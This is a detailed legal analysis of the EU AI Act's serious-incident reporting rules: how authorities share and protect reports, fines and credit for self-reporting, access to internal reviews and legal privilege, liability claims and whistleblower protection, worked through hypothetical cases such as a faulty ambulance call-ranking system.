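| Recipient | What the authority passes on | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Notice of every serious incident | Immediately |
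| Authorities in all other member states | Results of its evaluation and the corrections it required, if the breach extends beyond its own country | Without undue delay |
| An authority elsewhere in the EU that cannot finish an investigation without the information | Whatever is relevant to whether the product complies | Within 30 days of a request |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Notice of a reported breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and documents on request | Without undue delay for documents |
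| National competition authorities | Anything of potential interest under competition law | Once a year |
| European Central Bank | Anything relevant to its supervision of certain banks | Without delay |

The notice to the Commission goes through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. It must include the available details about the product, its supply chain and the risk, so it can contain much of the report's information even if the report isn't attached.

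The July 2026 amendment, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, changed how equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights get information. The original Article 77 covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III, and a body requesting documents only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The new text removes the limit to Annex III but requires the body to send its request to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't have the documents, it must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary. If the documents aren't enough to show whether someone's rights were breached, the body can also ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

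Suppose the company also reported the death as possible discrimination against second-language speakers. An equality body may see the report if it needs the information to enforce equality law. The amended article expressly allows authorities to exchange information to enforce other EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a report under the AI Act can probably support a discrimination case under a different law.

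### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 is the Act's main rule on confidentiality. It binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the outside organisations that certify some systems) and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must handle the information they obtain in a way that protects, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
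- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings
- classified information

The protection of investigations and proceedings mainly serves the authorities, because it makes it easier for them to punish the company that filed the report. If a journalist asks for the report, for example, the authority can refuse because publication might damage its case.

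The list does not mention employees' names, but it is open-ended, and data protection law also applies. An authority should therefore not make public the name of the analyst who found the error, though its own investigators can still see it and ask her what she knew.

Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This gives a company little protection against a fine, because imposing fines is one of those powers. The limit on requests also doesn't cover extra details that a company volunteers.

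Some information can reach people who are not bound by Article 78. The article does not affect warnings to the public or duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement.

These rules leave the receiving authority free to use a report as evidence. Article 14(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which applies to AI systems through Article 74 of the Act, allows authorities to use "any information, document, finding, statement, or any intelligence" as evidence in their investigations. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing doesn't change this.

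### The limit on the AI Office

The amendment added one limit on the purposes for which information may be used. Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This has much less effect than the similar-looking use restrictions in aviation law. The Act contains rules on enforcement, including fines, so the Office is still using the information for the Act's purpose when it fines a company for breaching the Act.

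The restriction does protect companies from some uses of their information under other laws. Suppose a company explains to the AI Office why the chatbot in its search engine gave dangerous medical advice. A recital in the amendment says that officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. It is unclear how this fits with Article 77, which lets authorities share information to enforce other laws on fundamental rights.

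The restriction may also fail to cover incident reports themselves. It applies to information collected under Article 75a, which deals with the Office's questions and inspections, but companies send incident reports to the Office under Article 75(1a). Read literally, the restriction protects a company's answers to follow-up questions but not the report that prompted them. A court might extend the protection to the report, since there is no obvious reason why lawmakers would have wanted to treat the two differently. The Act has no similar restriction for national authorities or for the supervision of general-purpose models.

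### Orders, withdrawals and recalls

Under Article 73, the authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. If the product poses a serious risk, the authority must ban it, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the danger. It must judge whether a risk is serious by how harmful the hazard is and how likely it is to occur. The existence of a safer competing product is not enough to establish a serious risk.

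The seven-day limit conflicts with the rule that an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before ordering a measure. In urgent cases, the authority can order the measure first and hear the company afterwards. An authority that wants to issue an order within seven days will therefore usually have to treat the case as urgent, even though the first report may be incomplete.

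A slower procedure under Article 79 applies when the authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk. The authority checks whether the system complies with the whole Act, not just the rule that the incident brought to its attention. If the system fails the check, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or remove the system in its own country. If neither another country nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must act too, so a report from one dispatch centre could lead to the software being taken off the market across the EU.

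Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that is dangerous, even if it meets every requirement. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

### Can an authority fine a company for failing to report?

Latham & Watkins warns companies that they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the reporting duty. The Act doesn't clearly support this for high-risk systems under national supervision. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 99(4) sets that maximum for breaches of listed provisions, and the list doesn't include Article 73, which contains the reporting duty.

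Article 16, which sets out providers' general duties, is on the list and gives authorities two indirect ways to impose such a fine. First, it requires providers to have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents. An authority could fine a company that has no such procedures, but it would be harder to fine one that has good procedures and misses a single deadline. Second, Article 16 requires providers to correct faults and inform authorities about systems that present a risk. A company that conceals a fault likely to cause another death will often breach this duty as well as Article 73.

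Deployers fare worse under the list because it includes Article 26, which requires them to tell the provider and the authority about a serious incident. If the dispatch centre concealed the death, it would directly face the €15 million maximum, unless national law exempts public bodies. The company that made the faulty software would not face that maximum for breaching Article 73. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this difference.

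National law may penalise a breach of Article 73, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. They can choose fines, warnings or other measures. A late report could therefore lead to a large fine in one country and only a warning in another, so a company has to check each country's law.

The AI Office doesn't have this problem because Article 75c(4) lets it impose fines up to the Article 99(4) maximum for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". This wording supports the view that lawmakers knew the list was incomplete. The Office can directly fine the recruitment company from the earlier example for a missing report if the company builds its ranking tool on its parent company's model, but if the company buys the model from an unrelated developer, any direct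 fine for the same failure depends on national law.

For general-purpose models, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant provisions, which should include the reporting duty in Article 55. The maximum is the same as under Article 99(4). Under Article 99, the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the smaller of the two amounts, so a small company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000 under Article 99(4).

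Article 99(5) sets a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if it is given "in reply to a request". A company's first report is not obviously a reply to a request, so the rule may not cover a misleading statement in it. The rule clearly applies if the company repeats the statement when the authority asks about it.

### Credit for reporting and cooperating

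Article 99(7) lists what authorities must consider, as appropriate, when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. The list includes how the authority learned of the breach, and in particular whether the company reported it. It also includes the company's cooperation, its efforts to reduce the harm and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A company that reports promptly and fixes the fault therefore has a good argument for a small fine or none at all.

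The AI Act doesn't specify how much reporting an incident would reduce a company's fine. The authority decides that after reading the report, so the company can't know the reduction in advance. Immunity would give the company something it could rely on before deciding what to disclose.

The credit may also be small. Under Article 99(7), authorities consider whether the company notified them of the *infringement*, while a report under Article 73 describes an incident. If the company reports the death but blames the call handler, it has not disclosed its own breach. An authority could also decide that a company doesn't deserve a lower fine for sending a report the law required. That argument would be weaker for a near miss that the company chose to disclose.

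Providers of general-purpose models have even less certainty. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the company has made, including those in the Code of Practice. It doesn't mention self-reporting, so the Commission could count OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach in the company's favour but isn't expressly required to.

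A company under the AI Office's supervision may gain more by settling under Article 75b. It can offer commitments during an investigation, and if the Office accepts them, the Office can make them binding and close the case without a fine. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or if the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information from the company. This gives a company a reason to be candid once an investigation has started, but it doesn't help one still deciding whether to report.

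### What the public can see

Article 73 does not require authorities to publish incident reports, but the Market Surveillance Regulation requires them to make public any information they consider relevant to protecting users, subject to confidentiality. If the authority thinks callers are still in danger, it can issue a warning that names the software. The dead woman's husband has no special right under Article 73 or 78 to read the company's report.

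The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties concerning the AI systems it supervises, including the names of the parties. The wording also seems to cover decisions to close a case because the Office found no grounds to act. If so, a company that reports a doubtful incident and is then cleared could still be named in a public decision.

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, also lets anyone who lives in the EU request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies and national authorities. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless a stronger public interest justifies disclosure.

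Article 78 doesn't exempt incident reports from this law. A journalist who requests a report during an investigation will probably get little. Once the case is over, the argument for withholding the report to protect the investigation is weaker, and the Commission may release a version without the trade secrets. Access to documents held by a national authority depends mainly on that country's law.

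### Does it pay to report a doubtful case?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents over the summer and may now face formal investigations, with possible fines that Stanciuc puts at up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission might have learned of some of these incidents anyway, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems. Even so, other companies may conclude that disclosing an incident makes an investigation more likely.

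Suppose the call-ranking company has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, so the maximum fine under Article 99(4) is €30 million. A patient dies after a short ambulance delay, and doctors disagree about whether a faster ambulance would have saved him. The company isn't sure whether it has to report the death, but suspects an investigation would find that it breached the accuracy requirements. Apart from the €30 million maximum, the figures below are invented.

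| | If the company reports | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the authority learns of the case | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that it then finds a breach | 50% | 50% |
| Total fine if it does | €3 million | €12 million |
| Average cost in fines | €1.5 million | €0.6 million |

On these numbers, silence is cheaper on average, even though the fine is €12 million if the authority finds out and only €3 million after a report. Silence costs less whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. Raising the fine for silence to the €30 million maximum would lower that threshold to 10%, which would only make the two choices equally expensive here. Cutting the fine after a report to €1 million would lower it to about 8%. A €2 million discount would therefore encourage reporting slightly more than adding €18 million to the fine for silence.

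Full immunity would encourage reporting even more, but it would let a careless company escape a fine by confessing. The calculation also leaves out the recall, lost customers and lawsuits that can follow a report, which make silence more tempting. On the other hand, if the same fault kills someone else, the company will have to explain why it concealed the first death. Some managers will also report because they think it is right.

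The chance of discovery depends heavily on who else knows. The dispatch centre has its own duty to inform the authority, so the company has little chance of hiding a death that the centre has linked to the software. But rejected applicants can't see how the recruitment company's software ranked them, so the authority would probably hear of a failure there only from the company or one of its employees. If the chance of discovery in that case were 2%, the fine for silence would have to be €150 million to balance a €3 million fine after a report. That is five times the maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

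## Can internal incident reviews be kept from regulators and courts?

An internal incident review is a company's own written account of what went wrong. The AI Act does not protect these reviews from the authorities, so a company will usually have to hand over the facts, and often candid parts such as an employee's admission of a mistake. The main exception is advice from an independent lawyer. Courts hearing compensation claims can also order companies to disclose evidence, though the rules for this vary more between countries.

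### What national authorities can demand

Article 21, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires a provider to answer an authority's reasoned request with all the information and documentation "necessary to demonstrate the conformity" of a high-risk system. The provider must also give access to the logs it controls. A company could argue that a review of a failure isn't necessary to demonstrate conformity, because it is more likely to show that the system doesn't conform.

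That argument probably won't help much, because authorities have other powers. Article 74(12) gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets it used to train and test the system, where they need this for their tasks. The Market Surveillance Regulation also lets them demand relevant documents about a product's compliance and inspect business premises without notice. These general powers cover deployers too, so the ambulance dispatch centre in the earlier example couldn't refuse to hand over its audit file just because another company made the software. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and to cooperate with the authority, so the provider can hardly claim that the findings are private.

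Source code has more protection. An authority may see it only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on other material have proved insufficient. The Act sets no such conditions for access to a programmer's email explaining what is wrong with the code.

Articles 21 and 74(12) apply to high-risk systems, so on the Commission's reading of the timetable they will have little practical effect before December 2027.

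### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under Article 75a(3), it can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The company must answer a request made by formal decision, though it can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

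Refusing to comply with a decision can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Office can also impose a penalty for each day of delay. The Act's wording is clumsy, but the maximum seems to be 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €137,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion.

The Office can also inspect. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU allows its officials to:

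- enter the company's business premises in the EU
- examine and copy records, whatever medium they are stored on
- ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records during the inspection

If national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, so deleting an internal review after such an order would itself be a breach.

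These powers closely resemble those the Commission uses against cartels, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* noted during the negotiations. But Article 75a(4) goes further than current practice by permitting remote inspections of AI companies. Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026), a report on a conference about reforming competition inspections, says nobody wants remote inspections, because searching a company's live systems is very different from searching a copy of selected data. Article 75a(4) doesn't specify whether officials may search a live system, such as the chat channel where engineers discuss a fault.

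For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on its powers under Articles 91 and 92, which it has been able to use since August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 91 allows it to request the documentation providers must draw up under Article 55, including records of serious incidents, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Unlike a "simple request", which a company may decline, this request carries the risk of a fine if the provider ignores it.

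Article 92 concerns access to the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, provides for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and for any level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. But neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials enter an office or question employees. The Commission can demand OpenAI's internal review of the Hugging Face breach under Article 91, but it can't use Article 92 to search for it.

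### Advice from lawyers

Legal professional privilege protects communications between a lawyer and a client. In *AM & S* (1982), a competition case, the Court of Justice recognised it in EU law, provided that the communication served the client's rights of defence and the lawyer was independent, meaning not employed by the client.

The first condition has become easier to meet. White & Case's *Navigating legal professional privilege under EU law in the age of AI* explains that in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, the Court later relied partly on the right to private life to extend protection to legal advice in general. But the lawyer must still be qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If an American company such as OpenAI asked only its outside lawyers in California to advise on the Hugging Face breach, EU privilege might not cover the advice.

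The second condition has hardly changed since the Court of Justice of the EU decided *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission & Ors* in 2010. In February 2003, Commission officials searched the Manchester offices of Akcros, a chemicals company, and copied documents, including two emails between its general manager and a lawyer in the legal department of Akzo, a related company. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, and his employment contract required Akzo to respect his professional independence. The Court held that an in-house lawyer cannot be treated the same way as an external one, whatever guarantees he has.

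The officials also took away handwritten notes that, according to the companies, the manager had made while talking to employees. A lower EU court upheld the Commission's refusal to return the notes and the emails, but the appeal concerned only the emails. Notes like these are the closest thing in the case to an incident review. White & Case explain that, under the same case law, a working document can be privileged even if nobody sends it to a lawyer, but only if the company wrote it *exclusively* to seek legal advice.

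A company therefore can't protect its whole review by sending a copy to a law firm. It could ask the firm to run the investigation that Article 73 requires, but a report that is also used to correct the system is not exclusively for legal advice. The company has a stronger claim to legal privilege over a separate memo that sets out the facts for its lawyer and asks whether it broke the law.

Privilege extends to an internal note that only reports an outside lawyer's advice, but probably not to an in-house lawyer's comments on it. AI companies are likely to use their own products to write such notes. The law firm White & Case warns that putting advice into a consumer chatbot may destroy the confidentiality that privilege depends on, though EU courts haven't yet ruled on this. If a manager asks a chatbot whether the company broke the law, the answer is unlikely to be privileged, because a chatbot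 is not a lawyer.

Commission competition officials argued in a November 2025 policy brief that there was no compelling reason to change the in-house rule, according to HSF Kramer's *No change for in-house lawyers' EU legal privilege status* (2025). Goodwin's *The In-House Lawyer Question* (2025) replied that the officials relied on formal distinctions and that the law had changed considerably since the founding cases. Goodwin's side has a good practical point about incident reviews. An in-house lawyer usually hears about a fault first and can get it fixed fastest, so a rule that discourages engineers from writing to that lawyer may delay the repair. But if every email copied to the legal department were privileged, a company could hide almost any review. Mayer Brown reported in June 2026 that reform was not yet under consideration.

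### The right not to incriminate oneself

Companies have only a narrow right to refuse to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach of competition law. The Commission may not force the company to give answers that amount to admitting the breach.

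For the call-ranking software, this would mean that the AI Office could ask when the company learned that the software misheard second-language speakers, and could demand the May audit. It couldn't make the company answer "Did you fail to correct a system you knew was unsafe?" But if an employee has already answered that question in a review, the company has to produce the review because it is an existing document. *Orkem* therefore gives a company less protection if it has asked itself that question in a review.

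Individuals have a stronger right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if their answers could establish their liability for an offence carrying criminal penalties, or administrative penalties of a criminal nature. It added that this right does not excuse every failure to cooperate. For example, it does not cover refusing to attend a hearing.

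It is less clear how this right would help an engineer during an inspection under the AI Act. The Act's fines normally fall on her employer, so her answers would usually put the company at risk, not her. She has a much stronger reason to stay silent if someone has died and she could face a criminal charge for negligence under national law. But Article 75c allows daily penalties against a company to compel complete answers during an inspection, and it has no rule for an employee who stays silent to protect herself. The company shouldn't have to pay penalties for her silence in that case, though no court has decided this under the Act.

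### Trade secrets

Trade-secret protection limits who may see a document, but a company can't use it to refuse to produce one. The authority receives the full text and must keep it confidential.

That confidentiality has exceptions, so even the victim of an AI incident has something to lose by sharing a candid review. Suppose Hugging Face voluntarily gives the Commission its own review of the July breach, and the Commission later opens a case against OpenAI. Under the Commission's procedural rules, OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the unredacted review once the Commission had sent OpenAI its preliminary findings. They couldn't show the confidential parts to OpenAI, and could use the document only for that case or related ones under the AI Act. A company agrees to this access when it volunteers a document. The Commission can refuse access in exceptional circumstances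 if disclosure would do more harm than good.

### Do the competition cases apply to AI?

The leading cases on privilege and self-incrimination mostly come from competition law, and the AI Act doesn't settle whether they apply. The Commission's procedural rules for general-purpose models mention neither right. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Legal Professional Privilege and In-house Lawyers* notes that nobody has yet confirmed whether the exclusion of in-house lawyers from privilege extends to the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act. Baker McKenzie's *European Union Competition Investigations* considers it "highly likely" that privilege itself applies under the Digital Markets Act. Madden, in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, discusses privilege as a possible exception to the AI Office's requests for documents on general-purpose models.

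The protection for outside lawyers almost certainly carries over to the AI Act, because it rests on fundamental rights rather than on a rule specific to cartels. *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* was a tax case. *Orkem* probably carries over too, because the Commission would again be demanding answers from a company that it may fine. The exclusion of in-house lawyers is the least certain part. A company could argue that a safety law, unlike competition law, should encourage employees to take problems to the legal department early. The Commission is more likely to apply the same rule in all its investigations, so a company would be unwise to rely on this argument.

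When a national authority runs its own investigation, national rules on privilege apply, as WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers* explains for competition cases. Ireland protects in-house lawyers' advice in such investigations, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Competition Law Investigations* (2025), and White & Case list France and Belgium among the countries that protect it under certain conditions. National authorities must still respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when they apply the AI Act, so they can't simply abolish the protection for outside lawyers.

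Whether an internal email is protected can therefore depend on who supervises the company. If a recruitment company in Dublin builds its software on a model from an unrelated developer, an Irish authority supervises it and Irish law may protect an email to its in-house lawyer. If the company uses its own model instead, the AI Office can probably read the same email. The email's status is unclear in a third case, where the Irish authority inspects the company on the AI Office's behalf. Article 75a(5) directs national officials to use their powers in accordance with national law, which suggests that Irish law would still protect the email. But Baker McKenzie describes the EU rule as covering competition investigations by national regulators acting as the Commission's agents, which suggests that the email would not be protected.

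### Claims for compensation

People harmed by an AI system may also want the internal review, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, should make it easier for some of them to get it. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to govern older products.

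A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must take trade secrets into account and can protect them, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

The directive also makes it risky to withhold evidence. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

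- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered
- the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management probably count as mandatory safety requirements, at least where they protect health. A review that concludes "we breached the Act" could therefore lead a court to presume a defect, but so could withholding the review after a court has ordered its disclosure. Courts can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

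Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many will meet the deadline. A delay would matter to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Courts in a country without the new rules would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant might still not get the new right to disclosure. Someone who loses out because of the delay may be able to sue the state.

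The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so the forty applicants who lost interviews because of the recruitment software couldn't use it. The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from 2022, might have helped them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

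The applicants would have to rely on national law and EU equality law instead. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn who got the job, but that a court deciding whether there are signs of discrimination may consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything. This gives the applicants some leverage over the employer but doesn't entitle them to the software company's review.

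Article 110 of the AI Act also lets consumer organisations enforce the Act through collective actions, in which courts can order disclosure of evidence. This might help borrowers turned down by a faulty credit-scoring system. It is less likely to help job applicants, who are not applying as consumers.

### A review with a timeline, an admission and legal advice

After the woman's death in June 2028, the call-ranking company writes a ten-page review. It starts with a timeline of the call and the software's errors. On page five, an engineer writes that she had known since 30 May that the software sometimes dropped words, and that she didn't warn the dispatch centres because she expected the new speech recognition to be ready within days. At the end, an outside lawyer from the national bar advises that the company probably breached its duty to inform deployers, and its in-house lawyer adds a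 page agreeing.

| Part of the review | National authority | AI Office, if it supervises the system | Court hearing the husband's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Yes, under Article 74 and the Market Surveillance Regulation | Yes, by formal decision or during an inspection | Yes, if his claim is plausible and the timeline is relevant |
| Engineer's admission | Yes, because it is an existing document | Yes, for the same reason | Probably, perhaps without her name |
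| Outside lawyer's advice | No | No | Probably not, but national law decides |
| In-house lawyer's page | Depends on national law | Probably | Depends on national law |

The company could remove the outside lawyer's pages and give the authority the rest. If officials arrive for an inspection, it should claim privilege before they copy anything. In *Akzo Nobel*, the Court held that a breach of privilege occurs when an official seizes the document, not when the Commission later relies on it. During the inspection in that case, in Manchester, the officials had insisted on looking briefly at the disputed papers to decide for themselves whether they were privileged. Storing the advice in a separate file would have reduced the risk that the officials read it while looking for something else.

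The engineer's admission is the most damaging page, and the company can't keep it from the authority. Her account suggests that the company's duty under Article 20 to correct the system and inform deployers had started by 30 May, and that she told nobody outside the company. The husband could use the same page to argue that the software was defective. The company could still rely on the cardiologist's evidence to reply that his wife would have died anyway.

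If a prosecutor considers charging the engineer with negligence, the engineer can refuse to answer questions about what she knew, but she can't withdraw what she has already written. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise her to explain the problem to her colleagues in person and leave it out of the review. Even then, AI Office officials could ask those colleagues what she told them.

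## What protects a person who reports?

EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation at work since 2 August 2026. Article 87, a single sentence, provides this protection by applying the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, to such reports. Lawmakers designed the Directive for people who expose breaches of law, so it gives much less help to someone who wants to report a near miss or their own mistake.

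### When Article 87 started to apply

Article 87 took effect on the Act's general application date, and the July 2026 amendment did not change its wording (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text). The Commission had warned that the Directive's ban on retaliation would not extend to reports about the AI Act until Article 87 took effect (Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, disagreed. It argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety.

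Relying on that argument was risky because the Directive's annex lists the laws it covers. Lawmakers amended the Directive to cover the Digital Markets Act, but for the AI Act they relied on Article 87 instead. This may still cause problems because each member state has its own law implementing the Directive, and some of these laws may not mention the AI Act. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch expected some countries to lag behind and cited a 2024 Commission report that found gaps in several national laws, including in the protection against retaliation. An employee could ask a court to interpret national law in line with Article 87, but would already have lost their job by then.

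People also have less to report about high-risk systems for now because, on the Commission's reading, nobody can breach the high-risk duties before December 2027. The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", but a breach is not clearly that likely when a company has another year to prepare.

### Who qualifies for protection

To be protected, a reporter must have learned of the breach through work. The Directive covers employees, civil servants, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach while applying. For example, an applicant could qualify if she discovered during recruitment that an employer's software marks down career gaps. Protection would matter to her if she feared that employers would blacklist her. The Directive also protects colleagues,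 relatives and people who help with the report if they could face retaliation at work.

To be protected, reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. According to the recitals, an honest mistake about the facts does not end the protection, and the reporter's motives are irrelevant. The protection covers reasonable suspicions but not rumours. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

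Suppose that on 1 June 2028 a tester at the call-ranking company hears that the company has found the fault in its speech recognition but has not warned the dispatch centres. He suspects a breach of the duty in Article 20 to inform deployers, but he doesn't have to prove it. He keeps his protection even if a manager had already telephoned every centre, as long as his suspicion was reasonable.

### Where to report

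Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within a further three months. The reporter can also go straight to a national authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first where that is likely to work, but the Directive doesn't require people to do so.

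A person who goes to the press is protected if he has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. He can go to the press immediately if he reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A fault that delays ambulances for people with heart attacks probably meets that test, but one that keeps people from getting job interviews might not.

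Whoever receives the report may not reveal the reporter's identity, or details from which somebody could work it out, without the reporter's explicit consent. The exception is when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, for example so that the accused company can defend itself. Member states can decide whether to accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection against retaliation as other reporters.

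### Retaliation and the burden of proof

The Directive bans any form of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a bad reference, intimidation and the early cancellation of a contract. Its most useful rule for employees shifts the burden of proof to the company. If the company dismisses the tester in July, he has to show only that he made a report and lost his job. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Minutes from April that record a decision to close his whole team might be enough.

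A secrecy clause in a person's contract doesn't stop them from reporting if they reasonably believe they have to disclose the information to reveal a breach. No agreement can waive these rights. But the Directive doesn't excuse a separate crime, so they could still face prosecution for breaking into a manager's email account to get the evidence.

### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's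 consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies but says it can't verify how they work in practice.

eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

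When the channel launched, the Office also invited information about other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". This covers more than breaches of the Act, so an employee could use the channel to describe a near miss. But the Office can't extend the Directive by inviting such reports. If the employer finds out who sent the report, protection from retaliation still depends on whether the report concerned a breach.

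The AI Office's channel has a weaker legal basis than the national ones. The Directive's duty of confidentiality binds member states, so the Office's promise to follow the same standard is voluntary. People who report to EU bodies get the same protection as those who report to national authorities, but the rule that lets them go public after three months refers to the national authorities' deadline. If the AI Office did nothing for three months, a cautious employee would also report to a national authority before talking to a journalist. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter foresaw this problem and, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asked for a channel with rights equal to the national ones, including on public disclosure.

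The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the channel's use, so it is hard to tell whether the channel works. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, where these are available centrally, but has no such rule for EU bodies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that anonymity, legal protection, advice, adequate staff and financial rewards make a programme more effective. The AI Office offers anonymity and some advice, but no rewards. All the cases involve people who came forward, so they are weaker evidence about what would have persuaded those who stayed silent.

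### People with no connection through work

The husband of the woman who died in June 2028 has no working relationship with the software company, so the Directive doesn't cover him. The European Union reasons that ordinary complainants don't need protection from retaliation because they don't depend on the organisation for their living. He can still complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which is open to any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach. The authority must take his complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle him to an investigation.

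The AI Office has a separate form for complaints about the systems it supervises. Complainants must identify themselves, and the form doesn't cover breaches of the duties on general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Act Complaint Tool*). Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about those breaches under Article 89(2), but they must also identify themselves (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

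| Route | Who can use it | Can they stay anonymous? | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's internal channel | Its workers, and others if the company allows | Depends on national law | Yes |
| National whistleblowing authority | People who learned of a breach through work | Depends on national law | Yes |
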